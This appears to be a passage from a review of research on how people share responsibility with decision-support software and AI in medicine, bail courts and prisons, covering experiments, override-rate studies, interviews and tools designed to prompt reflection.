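Another explanation is possible. According to the study's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, physicians in the prompt group also saw the AI's confidence level, which the protocol doesn't mention for the other groups. If only the prompt group saw it, those physicians had extra information about when to trust the advice. The published paper describes the responsibility arrangement as the only difference between the groups and does not discuss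 this possibility.

Liu and Wu also attribute part of the benefit to the prompt appearing at the moment of conflict rather than before the task. But they report that the full- and equal-responsibility groups also saw a message about their arrangement while they worked on each case. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the prompt's timing and content.

An older experiment suggests that a reminder to check is not always enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes students who performed simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes gave false instructions. The students knew that their gauges and map were always correct. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but this did not reduce the number of false instructions they followed. Students could easily learn to ignore a reminder that came with every instruction, whereas Liu and Wu's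 prompt appeared only after a disagreement.

Liu and Wu acknowledge that their prompt might also lose its effect over time. A radiologist who sees it several times a day for a year may click past it. The whole study session took about ten minutes, according to its clinical trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). That left less than a minute for each case, so anything that slowed physicians down might have helped.

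The registry entry dates from June 2026, almost five months after the study ended. Liu and Wu say they registered their plan elsewhere before collecting data. The journal's editor considered the risk of bias low, but the paper carries a notice that readers should carefully assess its claims about the main outcomes. A larger trial should test the accuracy result with separate groups for a plain request to recheck, a reminder of responsibility and the AI's confidence level, because we can't yet tell which of these improved the diagnoses.

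### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured felt responsibility directly. They recruited 274 participants online to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Partway through each flight, an alarm sounded and the drone handed over control. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. The participant then had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, supposedly intelligent software left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

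On the first nine flights, the software always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then gave separate ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. By a standard conversion of the test result, the number of available actions explained about 36% of the variation in the ranks of participants' responsibility ratings, which is a large effect. Those with one action also felt they had less influence over the crash and understood it less well.

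According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI did not change between the groups. In the detailed results, however, participants with one available action and those with six differed in how responsible they considered the AI. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect on participants' own responsibility, explaining about 4% of the variation in ranks. Judgments of the developer did not differ significantly.

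Participants with one available action, who felt least responsible, made the best decisions on the first nine flights because the software had removed every wrong action. Their only real alternative was to do nothing, which they did in only about 3% of decisions, so this result doesn't suggest that feeling less responsible improves decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening users' sense of responsibility if users still have a meaningful choice. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which leave a person in charge in name only. In the tenth flight, every participant faced a pseudo-choice, since no available action could save the drone. Participants with several options had no more control over that crash than those with one, but they felt more responsible for it. They may have been responding to the appearance of choice. They may also have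 been thinking of earlier crashes, which they had caused by choosing badly.

A doctor's guilt after an error is weak evidence that she could have prevented it. A lack of guilt doesn't excuse her either. She may feel none because she never looked at the scan.

The drone task also differs from the usual disagreement with decision support. Participants were not experts, and the software blocked the actions it had ruled out rather than recommending an answer they could override. A closer medical comparison is a prescribing system that blocks the drug a physician wants to order. If the system is wrong, she can't give the patient that drug, so she may not meet the control condition for responsibility.

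### Sharing a mistake with an AI or a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports that people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the person's teammate is an AI than when it is another human. In four studies with 1,801 participants, each participant read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans. The person's teammate was either an AI or a human colleague, and the story did not indicate which of the two had caused the mistake. Some participants imagined being the person on the team, while others judged someone else in that role.

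Participants divided responsibility between the two teammates on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average share they gave to themselves or to the person they were judging. The last column gives the size of the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | Person judged | Mistake | Share with a human colleague | Share with an AI | Effect size |
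|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Someone else | Filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Self | Loans that clients could not repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Self | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

(The paper gives both 64.59 and 65.59 for the second row, but only 64.59 fits its effect size.)

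The researchers attribute this difference to people's belief that an AI has less autonomy than a human. An AI works within limits that others set, so its human teammate seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the second study, participants' ratings of each teammate's autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point difference. Later studies tested two other explanations, that an AI teammate threatens people's self-worth and that people think an AI has less of a mind. Neither accounted for the difference.

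The evidence for the autonomy explanation is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy just after dividing responsibility, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The researchers also did not vary the AI's autonomy. Carro and Lagnado did in their hacking experiment, and their results support the explanation.

It is less clear that participants felt *more* responsible when their teammate was an AI. On a scale that divides responsibility between two parties, one party's share rises whenever the other's falls. Participants may have felt just as responsible in both cases but thought an AI could bear less responsibility than a colleague. Rating each party on a separate scale, as in the drone experiment, could have distinguished these possibilities.

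The researchers consider an even split the reasonable answer, because nothing in the story pointed to either teammate. That works for two humans, but if a program can't be morally responsible, as most writers on decision support believe, the AI's share should be zero however the mistake happened. Participants gave it between 35 and 52 points, which by that standard is too much rather than too little, though they had no way to assign any responsibility to the bank or the company that built the AI.

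The effect may also be smaller when an AI only gives advice. The differences in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* were two or three points, compared with 7 to 13 in the loan studies. In the advice experiment, everyone knew who had made the final choice, as they do when a radiologist signs a report, while the loan stories left this unclear. Observers in the advice experiment also didn't punish decision-makers differently for following an AI rather than a human, so small differences in assigned responsibility may not affect how people treat the decision-maker.

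### Whether feeling responsible improves decisions

The drone and loan experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why software reduced people's sense of responsibility in the first and an AI teammate increased it in the second. The drone experiment compared people who had one available action with people who had several, while the loan studies compared an AI teammate with a human one. Both results would make sense if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose, since neither a person with one available action nor an AI working within limits set by others seems free.

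On this view, a radiologist who can easily override her software may take more responsibility for a shared error than if she had worked with a colleague. She may take less if the hospital disciplines anyone who departs from the software's output.

Neither experiment shows that feeling responsible makes people decide better. Participants in the loan studies made no loan decisions, and the software largely determined how well people did in the drone task. Liu and Wu measured the quality of decisions but not felt responsibility. Their finding that physicians with the disagreement prompt claimed less credit therefore doesn't contradict the loan studies, in which people took a larger share of responsibility when working with an AI. Claiming credit for a diagnosis is different from accepting responsibility for a mistake, and Liu and Wu had no group that worked with a human colleague.

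Mosier, Skitka and colleagues came closer to testing both steps by having pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. So the hospital's rule could fail at the first step, because a person can be accountable without feeling it. The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is only a correlation, though, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

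The findings on imposed accountability are mixed. Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites two earlier studies in which accountability improved performance. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. Someone who must explain how she checked a flag has a reason to check it, but someone who will answer only for the outcome may decide that following the software is safer.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the computer aid had taken over responsibility for a task followed more of its false instructions and missed more of the problems it failed to report. The students answered questions about responsibility after finishing the task, so some may have been excusing mistakes they had noticed. Similarly, several of the German trainees said that a language model's support made decisions feel easier while their professional responsibility stayed the same, and that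 this could be misleading.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A hospital might therefore get more careful decisions by putting last year's scan next to a flagged image than by reminding the radiologist that she is responsible.

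In Skitka's experiment with the "Verify" reminder, teaching students how people over-rely on automated aids worked better than telling them to check. Students taught about over-reliance followed an average of 2.6 out of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 among those who had the usual training. Students told in training that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, which was not a clear improvement. Even the training about over-reliance didn't help students notice problems the aid failed to report.

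## Records and interviews from systems in use

Unlike researchers running an experiment, courts, prisons and hospitals often don't know which of the software's answers are wrong, so their records rarely show whether the person in charge decided well. They can most easily measure the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the system's output.

### How often professionals override

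*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge there decides whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. A program gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for risk of a new arrest, and release, sometimes with regular check-ins, for everyone else.

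The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode the program 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because the program recommended release in about 84% of cases, the two kinds of override were about equally common. The figures also count a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay the bail the judge had set, so some of the detentions were less deliberate than the word "override" suggests.

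Elsewhere, staff mostly use overrides to raise risk ratings. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) analyses 40,539 people in Ontario whom staff had assessed with a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. In Quebec, staff using a similar tool for young offenders overrode it in about a third of cases, nearly always upwards, and their changes did not make the ratings better at predicting who would reoffend.

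Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. It scores 43 risk factors and, according to an outside audit, had affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022 (Euronews, 2024). Professionals make the final decision about parole, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation describes staff as mostly accepting RisCanvi's output by default.

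At the other extreme are the warnings that hospital software gives about drug interactions and allergies, which physicians override often.

### Why the rate is hard to interpret

A high override rate can result from good judgement or from not reading the warnings. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's prescribing software issues 1,000 warnings, 50 of which concern a real danger. One physician reads them all, acts on those 50 and dismisses the other 950. Another reads none, acts on 50 at random and dismisses the rest. Both have an override rate of 95%, but the second physician acts on only two or three of the dangerous warnings on average.

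Low override rates are just as ambiguous. If software is right in 98 cases out of 100, a perfect expert would override it twice. An expert who never overrides it may have stopped checking its output, or may have had a run of cases that the software got right. A hospital that set a target for overrides would therefore get more overrides, but not necessarily better decisions.

To tell good overrides from bad ones, someone has to know what would have happened otherwise, and usually nobody does. A judge's mistaken release appears in the records as soon as the police arrest the defendant again. But if she detains a harmless person against the program's advice, her mistake will never appear there, because nobody can observe whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime if released.

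Even recorded outcomes can mislead. The high-risk defendants whom judges released against the program's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than the low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. This difference does not by itself show that the judges decided badly, because the program had already rated the first group as riskier. A judge who released only the safest members of that group could still have seen more misconduct among them than among low-risk defendants.

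The Eticas Foundation cites a study of 410 prisoners in Catalonia who got temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. A medium risk is compatible with either outcome, and to override the right ratings, staff would have had to know in advance which prisoners would not reoffend. The figure therefore doesn't show that staff should have overridden 42.7% of those ratings.

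### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the judges had followed the program's ranking. A judge may override the program because she disagrees about who is riskier, or she may agree about that but want to release more or fewer people. Only the first kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so they compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants as she does, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores.

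Judges detained some of the people whom this imaginary program would have released, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the court's rota. Defendants who came to court at the same time and place got whichever judge was on duty, so different judges saw similar groups of people but released different shares of them.

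An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. At the same release rate, the program would release the 80% of all defendants with the lowest scores. Some judges release 80% of this group, and 13% of those they release commit misconduct. Others release 90% of it, and the figure is 14%. If the trend continues, the program, which releases the whole group, would have a rate of 15%. The judge's choices have therefore raised misconduct by three percentage points compared with the program's.

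Without the rota, researchers using the records could only assume that everyone in detention would have behaved well if released, or that everyone would have behaved badly. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, under those assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They use it to estimate that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. At the same release rate, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the economists estimated the trend in other ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

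The better and worse judges overrode the program at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores and recorded characteristics. A court therefore could not have identified the better judges by ranking them by override rate.

These results are less useful for judging individuals. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably. The study can show that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but it usually can't show that a particular judge did, much less that a particular override was careless.

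The method also requires an agreed measure of success. The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a lower misconduct rate at the same release rate means better decisions. Medicine has no single measure like this. In the embolism case, Dr Parker withholds a blood thinner partly because the patient fears it. Someone who compared only clots would count her respect for his wishes as an error.

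### What the better judges did differently

The two groups of judges treated the program's inputs in much the same way, so Angelova and colleagues looked at how the judges used information that the program ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest was not evidence about the later defendants.

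In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about causes only suggestive.

The judges' working conditions may also matter. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the program's data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a paper about RisCanvi, cites research in which risk assessments were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method but could overrule the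 model. Prison staff may have more time to get to know a prisoner, which could help explain this more favourable result.

Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and many physicians did no better than chance. Another study they cite found that physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines rather than software, but the physician faces the same choice between a general rule and her own judgment of the case.

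### Overriding when someone may be watching

Wrong releases are much more visible than wrong detentions, so a professional who fears blame has a reason to override towards caution. The Ontario figures fit this explanation, as do the recommendations of the officers who prepared reports for the bail judges. The officers suggested overriding the program in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. But staff may also override towards caution because they know of dangers that a tool leaves out.

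A recommendation can make judges more willing to be lenient if they expect it to reduce their blame for mistakes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some judges followed them because they expected to share the blame, rather than because they saw the defendant differently. Those judges may have overestimated this protection, since participants in Ozer and colleagues' experiment did not blame a judge any less when an algorithm had also recommended probation.

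Public scrutiny can also push judges towards the system's harsher recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so greater accountability to voters had not made the judges more accurate.

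Institutions may also disagree with their critics about how much a score matters. Spain's prison service uses a score from the 1990s to help decide which prisoners get temporary leave. A spokesperson told Civio that the score is not a determining factor and that the decision depends on a broader study by the prison's technical team. Civio's report, *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), describes the score as a "whitewash" for the board that makes the decision and as a compelling reason in court. The spokesperson and Civio could both be right if the board reaches its own view first and then cites the score when it supports that view.

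### The control problem

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent, trust it too much or doubt their own judgement. Researchers call this the *control problem*, which is different from the control condition for responsibility. Automation bias is one part of it, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several others in 1983. If an institution uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the human supervisor has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's answers to accept. Nobody can watch attentively for long when almost nothing goes wrong. People who stop doing a task by hand also gradually lose the skill they would need to correct the machine.

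Inattention does the most harm when a system's errors are rare enough that people stop expecting them but common enough to hurt someone. People closely watch a machine that often fails, and when a machine almost never fails, their inattention does little harm. Both experts and beginners are prone to complacency, and training does little to prevent it.

A low override rate can be worrying even when every recorded override is correct. Suppose a program is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, and staff override it four times and are right each time. An auditor who reviewed only the overrides would find perfect judgement, although staff had let 16 errors through. To find those, the auditor would have to examine a sample of the cases where staff agreed with the program.

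The Catalan reports of frequent agreement are consistent with the control problem, but they don't prove it, because professionals may have reached the same conclusions independently. Staff also sometimes have no valid assessment to agree with. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because nobody had done one or because it had passed its six-month limit. An override rate excludes these cases, even though staff may bear more responsibility in them than in an ordinary disagreement.

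In child welfare, disagreements between staff and a model can disappear before anyone records them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk model to help decide whether to follow up calls about possible child abuse. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes how they were tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the model's. Other research on child welfare, though, suggests that caseworkers' overrides may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

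One possible remedy is the *catch trial*, in which the institution inserts a wrong output to see whether staff notice. A hospital could use these trials to measure the share of known errors that its radiologists catch, which it can't learn from an override rate. It would have to correct each planted error before it affected a patient. Radiologists who knew about the trials might also be more careful than usual, although encouraging that care would be part of the purpose.

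One option is to let software make the decisions it can safely make without human supervision. In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer planned software that could approve simple claims by itself but could not decline any. Staff would handle everything it didn't approve, so a person would be accountable for every refusal.

Because of the control problem, an institution that gives a supervisor hundreds of nearly perfect outputs to check can predict that her attention will fade. It therefore shares the blame for the errors she misses.

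### What practitioners and patients say about responsibility

Interviews can reveal what records leave out, such as whether staff feel able to refuse a recommendation and whom they expect to take the blame. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people about the use of AI in radiology departments, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Most were radiologists or radiation specialists, and many had helped set the rules for AI in their hospital or profession.

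In an interview, one UK radiologist described a conflict they had only heard about, which was much like the head-scan case. Software reported a bleed, but a radiologist reviewed the scan and found none. The treating physician, who could also see the software's output, insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm this. The case shows that a radiologist's override need not end the disagreement. Anyone else who can see the software's flag may reopen the disagreement, and may then also have to answer for ignoring the flag.

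Almost all interviewees thought that the clinician who uses the software bears final responsibility for what happens to the patient. They usually meant the person who signed the report or acted on it. Some gave legal liability as the reason, and others cited professional norms, duties to patients or software companies' unwillingness to accept responsibility. That unwillingness explains why clinicians end up responsible, but it doesn't show that they should be. A few interviewees named the hospital or thought the company should share responsibility. One said that nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith, which is close to accepting a responsibility gap.

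*Bridging perspectives* (Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki, 2026), a smaller study in Finland, found similar views among doctors and the people who build the software. It interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in late 2024, five of the nine by email. Most in both groups left final responsibility for clinical decisions with health professionals. But some of the AI experts said this depended on developers clearly defining what a tool is for and training people to use it within those limits. If developers don't, responsibility may shift back to them.

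The doctors' accounts suggest that developers don't always meet this condition. One said that AI experts are unable to teach health professionals exactly what the software does and doesn't do. Another described a project in which the hospital had to test and introduce a tool for reconstructing MRI images without the supplier's support. By the AI experts' own standard, developers in such cases keep some of the responsibility. The study had only nine participants, so it can't show how common this is.

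For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 patients at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, then interviewed 16 of them and 11 physicians. The physicians consistently said that they remain responsible but have no control over how the systems are designed or how they work. One radiologist thought it would be better if developers took responsibility, and said the software was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and answer for it.

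A physician who can reject the software's output still controls her own diagnosis, but she may not know what the software does badly, so the complaint mainly concerns the knowledge condition. The radiologist's remark about money raises a separate question about whether the arrangement is fair. It can be unfair to make physicians answer for a product they can't change, even if they can answer for how they used it.

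The patients in Liège also wanted a physician to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were more willing to accept a physician's error than an error by AI, apparently because a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened. In the survey, 45% would have liked AI tools to be used in their diagnosis, 45% were uncertain and 10% would not have. Among those uncertain or unwilling, about half rated accountability for errors as a high concern.

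These answers reflect expectations more than experience. The survey and interviews described a future tool that would help decide whether a patient needs a biopsy, and only four of the 51 patients knew that AI had played a part in their own diagnosis. The interviewers also asked patients whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, which left out the hospital. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that how they asked about responsibility may partly explain why the answers centred on physicians. Even with better questions, a near-unanimous answer would show what patients and physicians accept, but not whether a physician who defers to a wrong output deserves blame.

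People agree much less about who should check whether the software works. Some of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed thought each department should monitor its own tools, while others wanted the UK's National Health Service or an independent body to do it. One US radiologist said that practices suddenly realise they have five tools and aren't really tracking quality for any of them. Another said their hospital lacked resources, so it trusted the companies to report how well the products performed. A UK scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring until people agreed whose job it was. Until someone monitors the software, a radiologist who disagrees with it may have to decide without knowing how often it is wrong on her own hospital's patients.

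## Questioning the user before the decision is final

Catch trials can reveal that staff have stopped checking a system's output, but only afterwards. Haselager and colleagues want to prevent this with a second program that questions the expert while she can still change her mind. They call it a *reflection machine*. It recommends no answer of its own, and works in four steps:

1. The decision support system recommends an answer.
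2. The expert decides, either following the recommendation or departing from it.
3. The reflection machine asks one question about her decision.
4. The expert keeps her answer or changes it, and the decision becomes final.

A team that included two of the same researchers built a first prototype in 2022. They illustrate the idea with a child who has abdominal pain, which could have causes ranging from appendicitis to stress or abuse at home. A general practitioner (GP) examines the child and enters the findings, the software suggests winter flu, and the GP accepts that diagnosis. The reflection machine then asks whether the GP has considered how the child experienced school that week. If the parent says the child has been dreading school, the GP has a new explanation to consider. If school has been fine, the question has taken a minute and the GP can be a little more confident about the flu.

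The GP has already seen the system's suggestion by the time the question appears, so the answer in the second step isn't independent. Kempt and Nagel's worry that a physician might construct a diagnosis to fit the output therefore applies here too. The question can only help her notice when she has done so.

### From "Are you sure?" to a rival diagnosis

The prototype's designers describe five methods, or modules, for producing the question. Two are simple controls, and the other three compare the GP's diagnosis with something else.

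| Module | What it compares with the GP's diagnosis | Question about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | Are you sure? |
| Informed | Nothing, but it mentions something specific to the case | Are the child's teeth coming through? |
| Correctness | The system's diagnosis | A question about school, if the system relied on that and the GP on eating habits |
| Consistency | The child's symptoms | A question about fever, since a child with flu would usually have one |
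| Differential | A diagnosis that the reflection machine produces itself | Has anyone checked for bruises? |

The comparisons need very little medical knowledge. A table records how strongly each possible diagnosis goes with each symptom, and the program checks the GP's diagnosis against the case. Its confidence in that diagnosis is

1 − (total difference) / 2*n*

where *n* is the number of symptoms compared. The 2 is there because absent symptoms count as negative numbers, so a single difference can be as large as 2.

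Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu has values of 0.9 for fever, 0.7 for tiredness and 0.4 for abdominal pain. The child has values of −0.9 (no fever), 0.7 and 0.6. The differences are 1.8, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 2, so the confidence is 1 − 2/6, or about 67%. Fever accounts for most of the difference, so the program asks about it.

The designers tried the modules on two medical and two legal cases, each with four possible answers. They had no real data on how often symptoms and illnesses go together, so they filled the table with random values and repeated the test 50 times. They considered a question better than "Are you sure?" if its score was below 25%, the chance that a blind guess among four answers would be right. About nine-tenths of the consistency module's scores met this standard, compared with about a fifth of the correctness module's. But the designers had written every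 case to include evidence for all four answers, so some of the evidence would conflict with any answer the user chose. The test therefore shows that the program can find something to object to, but it doesn't show whether the objections are good.

The correctness module also produces no questions when the user agrees with the system, which is when automation bias causes harm. The differential module is meant to cover those cases, but in the tests the designers gave it the system's answer instead of a diagnosis of its own, so it failed in the same cases. Of the three modules, only the consistency module could then question a user who had accepted a wrong recommendation. The designers conclude that the modules may work best in combination.

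### Choosing the evidence to ask about

Haselager and colleagues propose a more general rule for choosing questions. The program should look for the weakest evidence for the decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing evidence that would have made a large difference to the recommendation, such as the result of a test that nobody has done.

Their example involves the Dutch tool for chronic back pain. A man of 40 has had lower back pain for over a year. Physiotherapy hasn't helped, and he takes morphine, can't work and feels depressed. After he walks about 500 metres, the pain gets worse and spreads to both legs, but the leg pain goes away when he rests. He tends to lean forward and finds walking downhill harder than uphill. The tool estimates a 28% chance that he will benefit from surgery, and the surgeon sends him to a pain management programme. He becomes more positive,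 but the pain persists. A physiotherapist on the programme then wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that contains the spinal nerves. An MRI scan confirms it, and three months after surgery his symptoms are gone.

The rule could produce three useful questions about this man. The weakest evidence for the pain programme might be his depression, which the pain could have caused. The strongest evidence for surgery is how his symptoms change with walking, rest and posture, and the missing evidence is the MRI scan.

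A missing test can matter a great deal. Suppose a fifth of patients with the same questionnaire answers have stenosis and an 80% chance of benefiting from surgery, while the rest have a 15% chance. The average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. The tool's figure would then be correct for the group but badly misleading for almost everyone in it who has stenosis. The surgeon can't tell from the 28% whether the man has stenosis, but a scan would show it.

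The example is persuasive partly because we know how it ends. Haselager and colleagues chose a patient for whom there was a right question to ask, but a machine that questioned every referral would also raise the possibility of stenosis for many patients who don't have it. If a program contains enough knowledge to ask about stenosis, one might also expect the decision support system to use that knowledge. Haselager and colleagues agree that the tool would ideally have suggested surgery, but say it can't deal adequately with cases on which there is little or no data. Asking does require less data than predicting. A program could prompt the surgeon to consider a scan because of the man's walking pattern, even if it couldn't estimate how well he would do after surgery.

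How useful a question is also depends on who sees it. A question about posture, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know what posture could indicate. Surgeons told the researchers that the tool is very helpful, but most also know that it can encourage tunnel vision. Haselager and colleagues expect patients with low scores for surgery to eventually see physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate.

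### Ten kinds of question

The rule identifies relevant evidence but doesn't cover everything a user might overlook. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists ten subjects for questions. The list combines a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to make students examine their reasoning, with a collection of questions users commonly ask about AI systems. The examples below apply the list to the man with back pain.

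| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | Does "leg pain" in his questionnaire mean one leg or both? |
| Relevance of the data | How relevant is his depression to this choice? |
| Dataset | Did the tool's data include many patients with stenosis? |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | Does it follow from his answers that surgery wouldn't help? |
| Alternatives | What else could explain leg pain that stops when he rests? |
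| The decision-maker's assumptions | Are you assuming that he needs no scan because his reflexes are normal? |
| Preferences of those affected | Would he accept the risks of surgery in order to walk further? |
| Consequences | What will happen to him if the programme fails? |
| Smaller changes | Could he do something first that would make surgery more likely to work? |
| Model behaviour | Would the recommendation be different if he were two years older? |

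Some of these subjects are unrelated to the software's accuracy. For example, a question about preferences would suit Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER over the blood thinner.

The questions about the dataset and the model's behaviour are harder to justify. Fischer and colleagues say that users shouldn't have to assess how well a system performs, because that would unfairly shift responsibility to them from developers and regulators. Yet a surgeon who is asked whether the tool's data included enough patients with stenosis can't answer unless the developer has told her. If she doesn't know, someone else should have given her that information. Fischer and colleagues hope that such gaps in users' knowledge will lead developers to talk with the organisations that use their products. A hospital could speed this up by sending these questions to the developer before asking a surgeon.

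Questions can also be leading. "Did you consider that he might have stenosis?" comes close to recommending a diagnosis. Fischer and colleagues therefore advise designers to write questions with experts in the field rather than generate them with large language models, which might produce irrelevant or unreliable ones. They cite a 2022 paper for this, and language models have improved a great deal since. But a more capable model could still ask leading questions, and they might be harder to resist.

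An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher reviewed the list of questions for Fischer and colleagues and found it relevant. One of them pointed out that it is hard to generate questions about information missing from the dataset. Three education researchers thought the list would also suit teachers who use software to set exercises. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether the questions improve decisions and leave that to later work.

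### Student experiments

Several early tests come from bachelor's theses at Radboud University, where the idea originated. In *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (van Eerdt, 2021), students judged two medical and two legal cases in an online questionnaire. Each case included a recommendation that van Eerdt had picked at random and presented as the output of a decision support system. After one case of each type, students also got a prepared question that challenged their answer. They then rated statements such as "I made my diagnosis completely independently" from 1 to 7. Of the 42 people who opened the questionnaire, 20 finished it. The table shows their average *sense of agency*, meaning how far they felt in control of the decision.

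| Participants | Medical case with a question | Medical case without | Legal case with a question | Legal case without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 medical students | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 12 other students | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

(The thesis gives the other students' difference between the two medical cases as 0.488, but its own averages imply about 0.23.)

Medical students felt slightly less in control when they got a question, and the other students felt slightly more. Van Eerdt says that strictly speaking nothing can be concluded from so few people. Even a larger sample couldn't have isolated the effect of the question, because it always came with the same two cases, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Students changed their answers after three of the 40 questions, and no medical student did so. The cases had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether these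 changes were improvements. Another thesis, *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhashime, 2021), reports that users seemed to prefer having a falsification machine alongside the decision support system and appeared to have more control, but its sample was also small.

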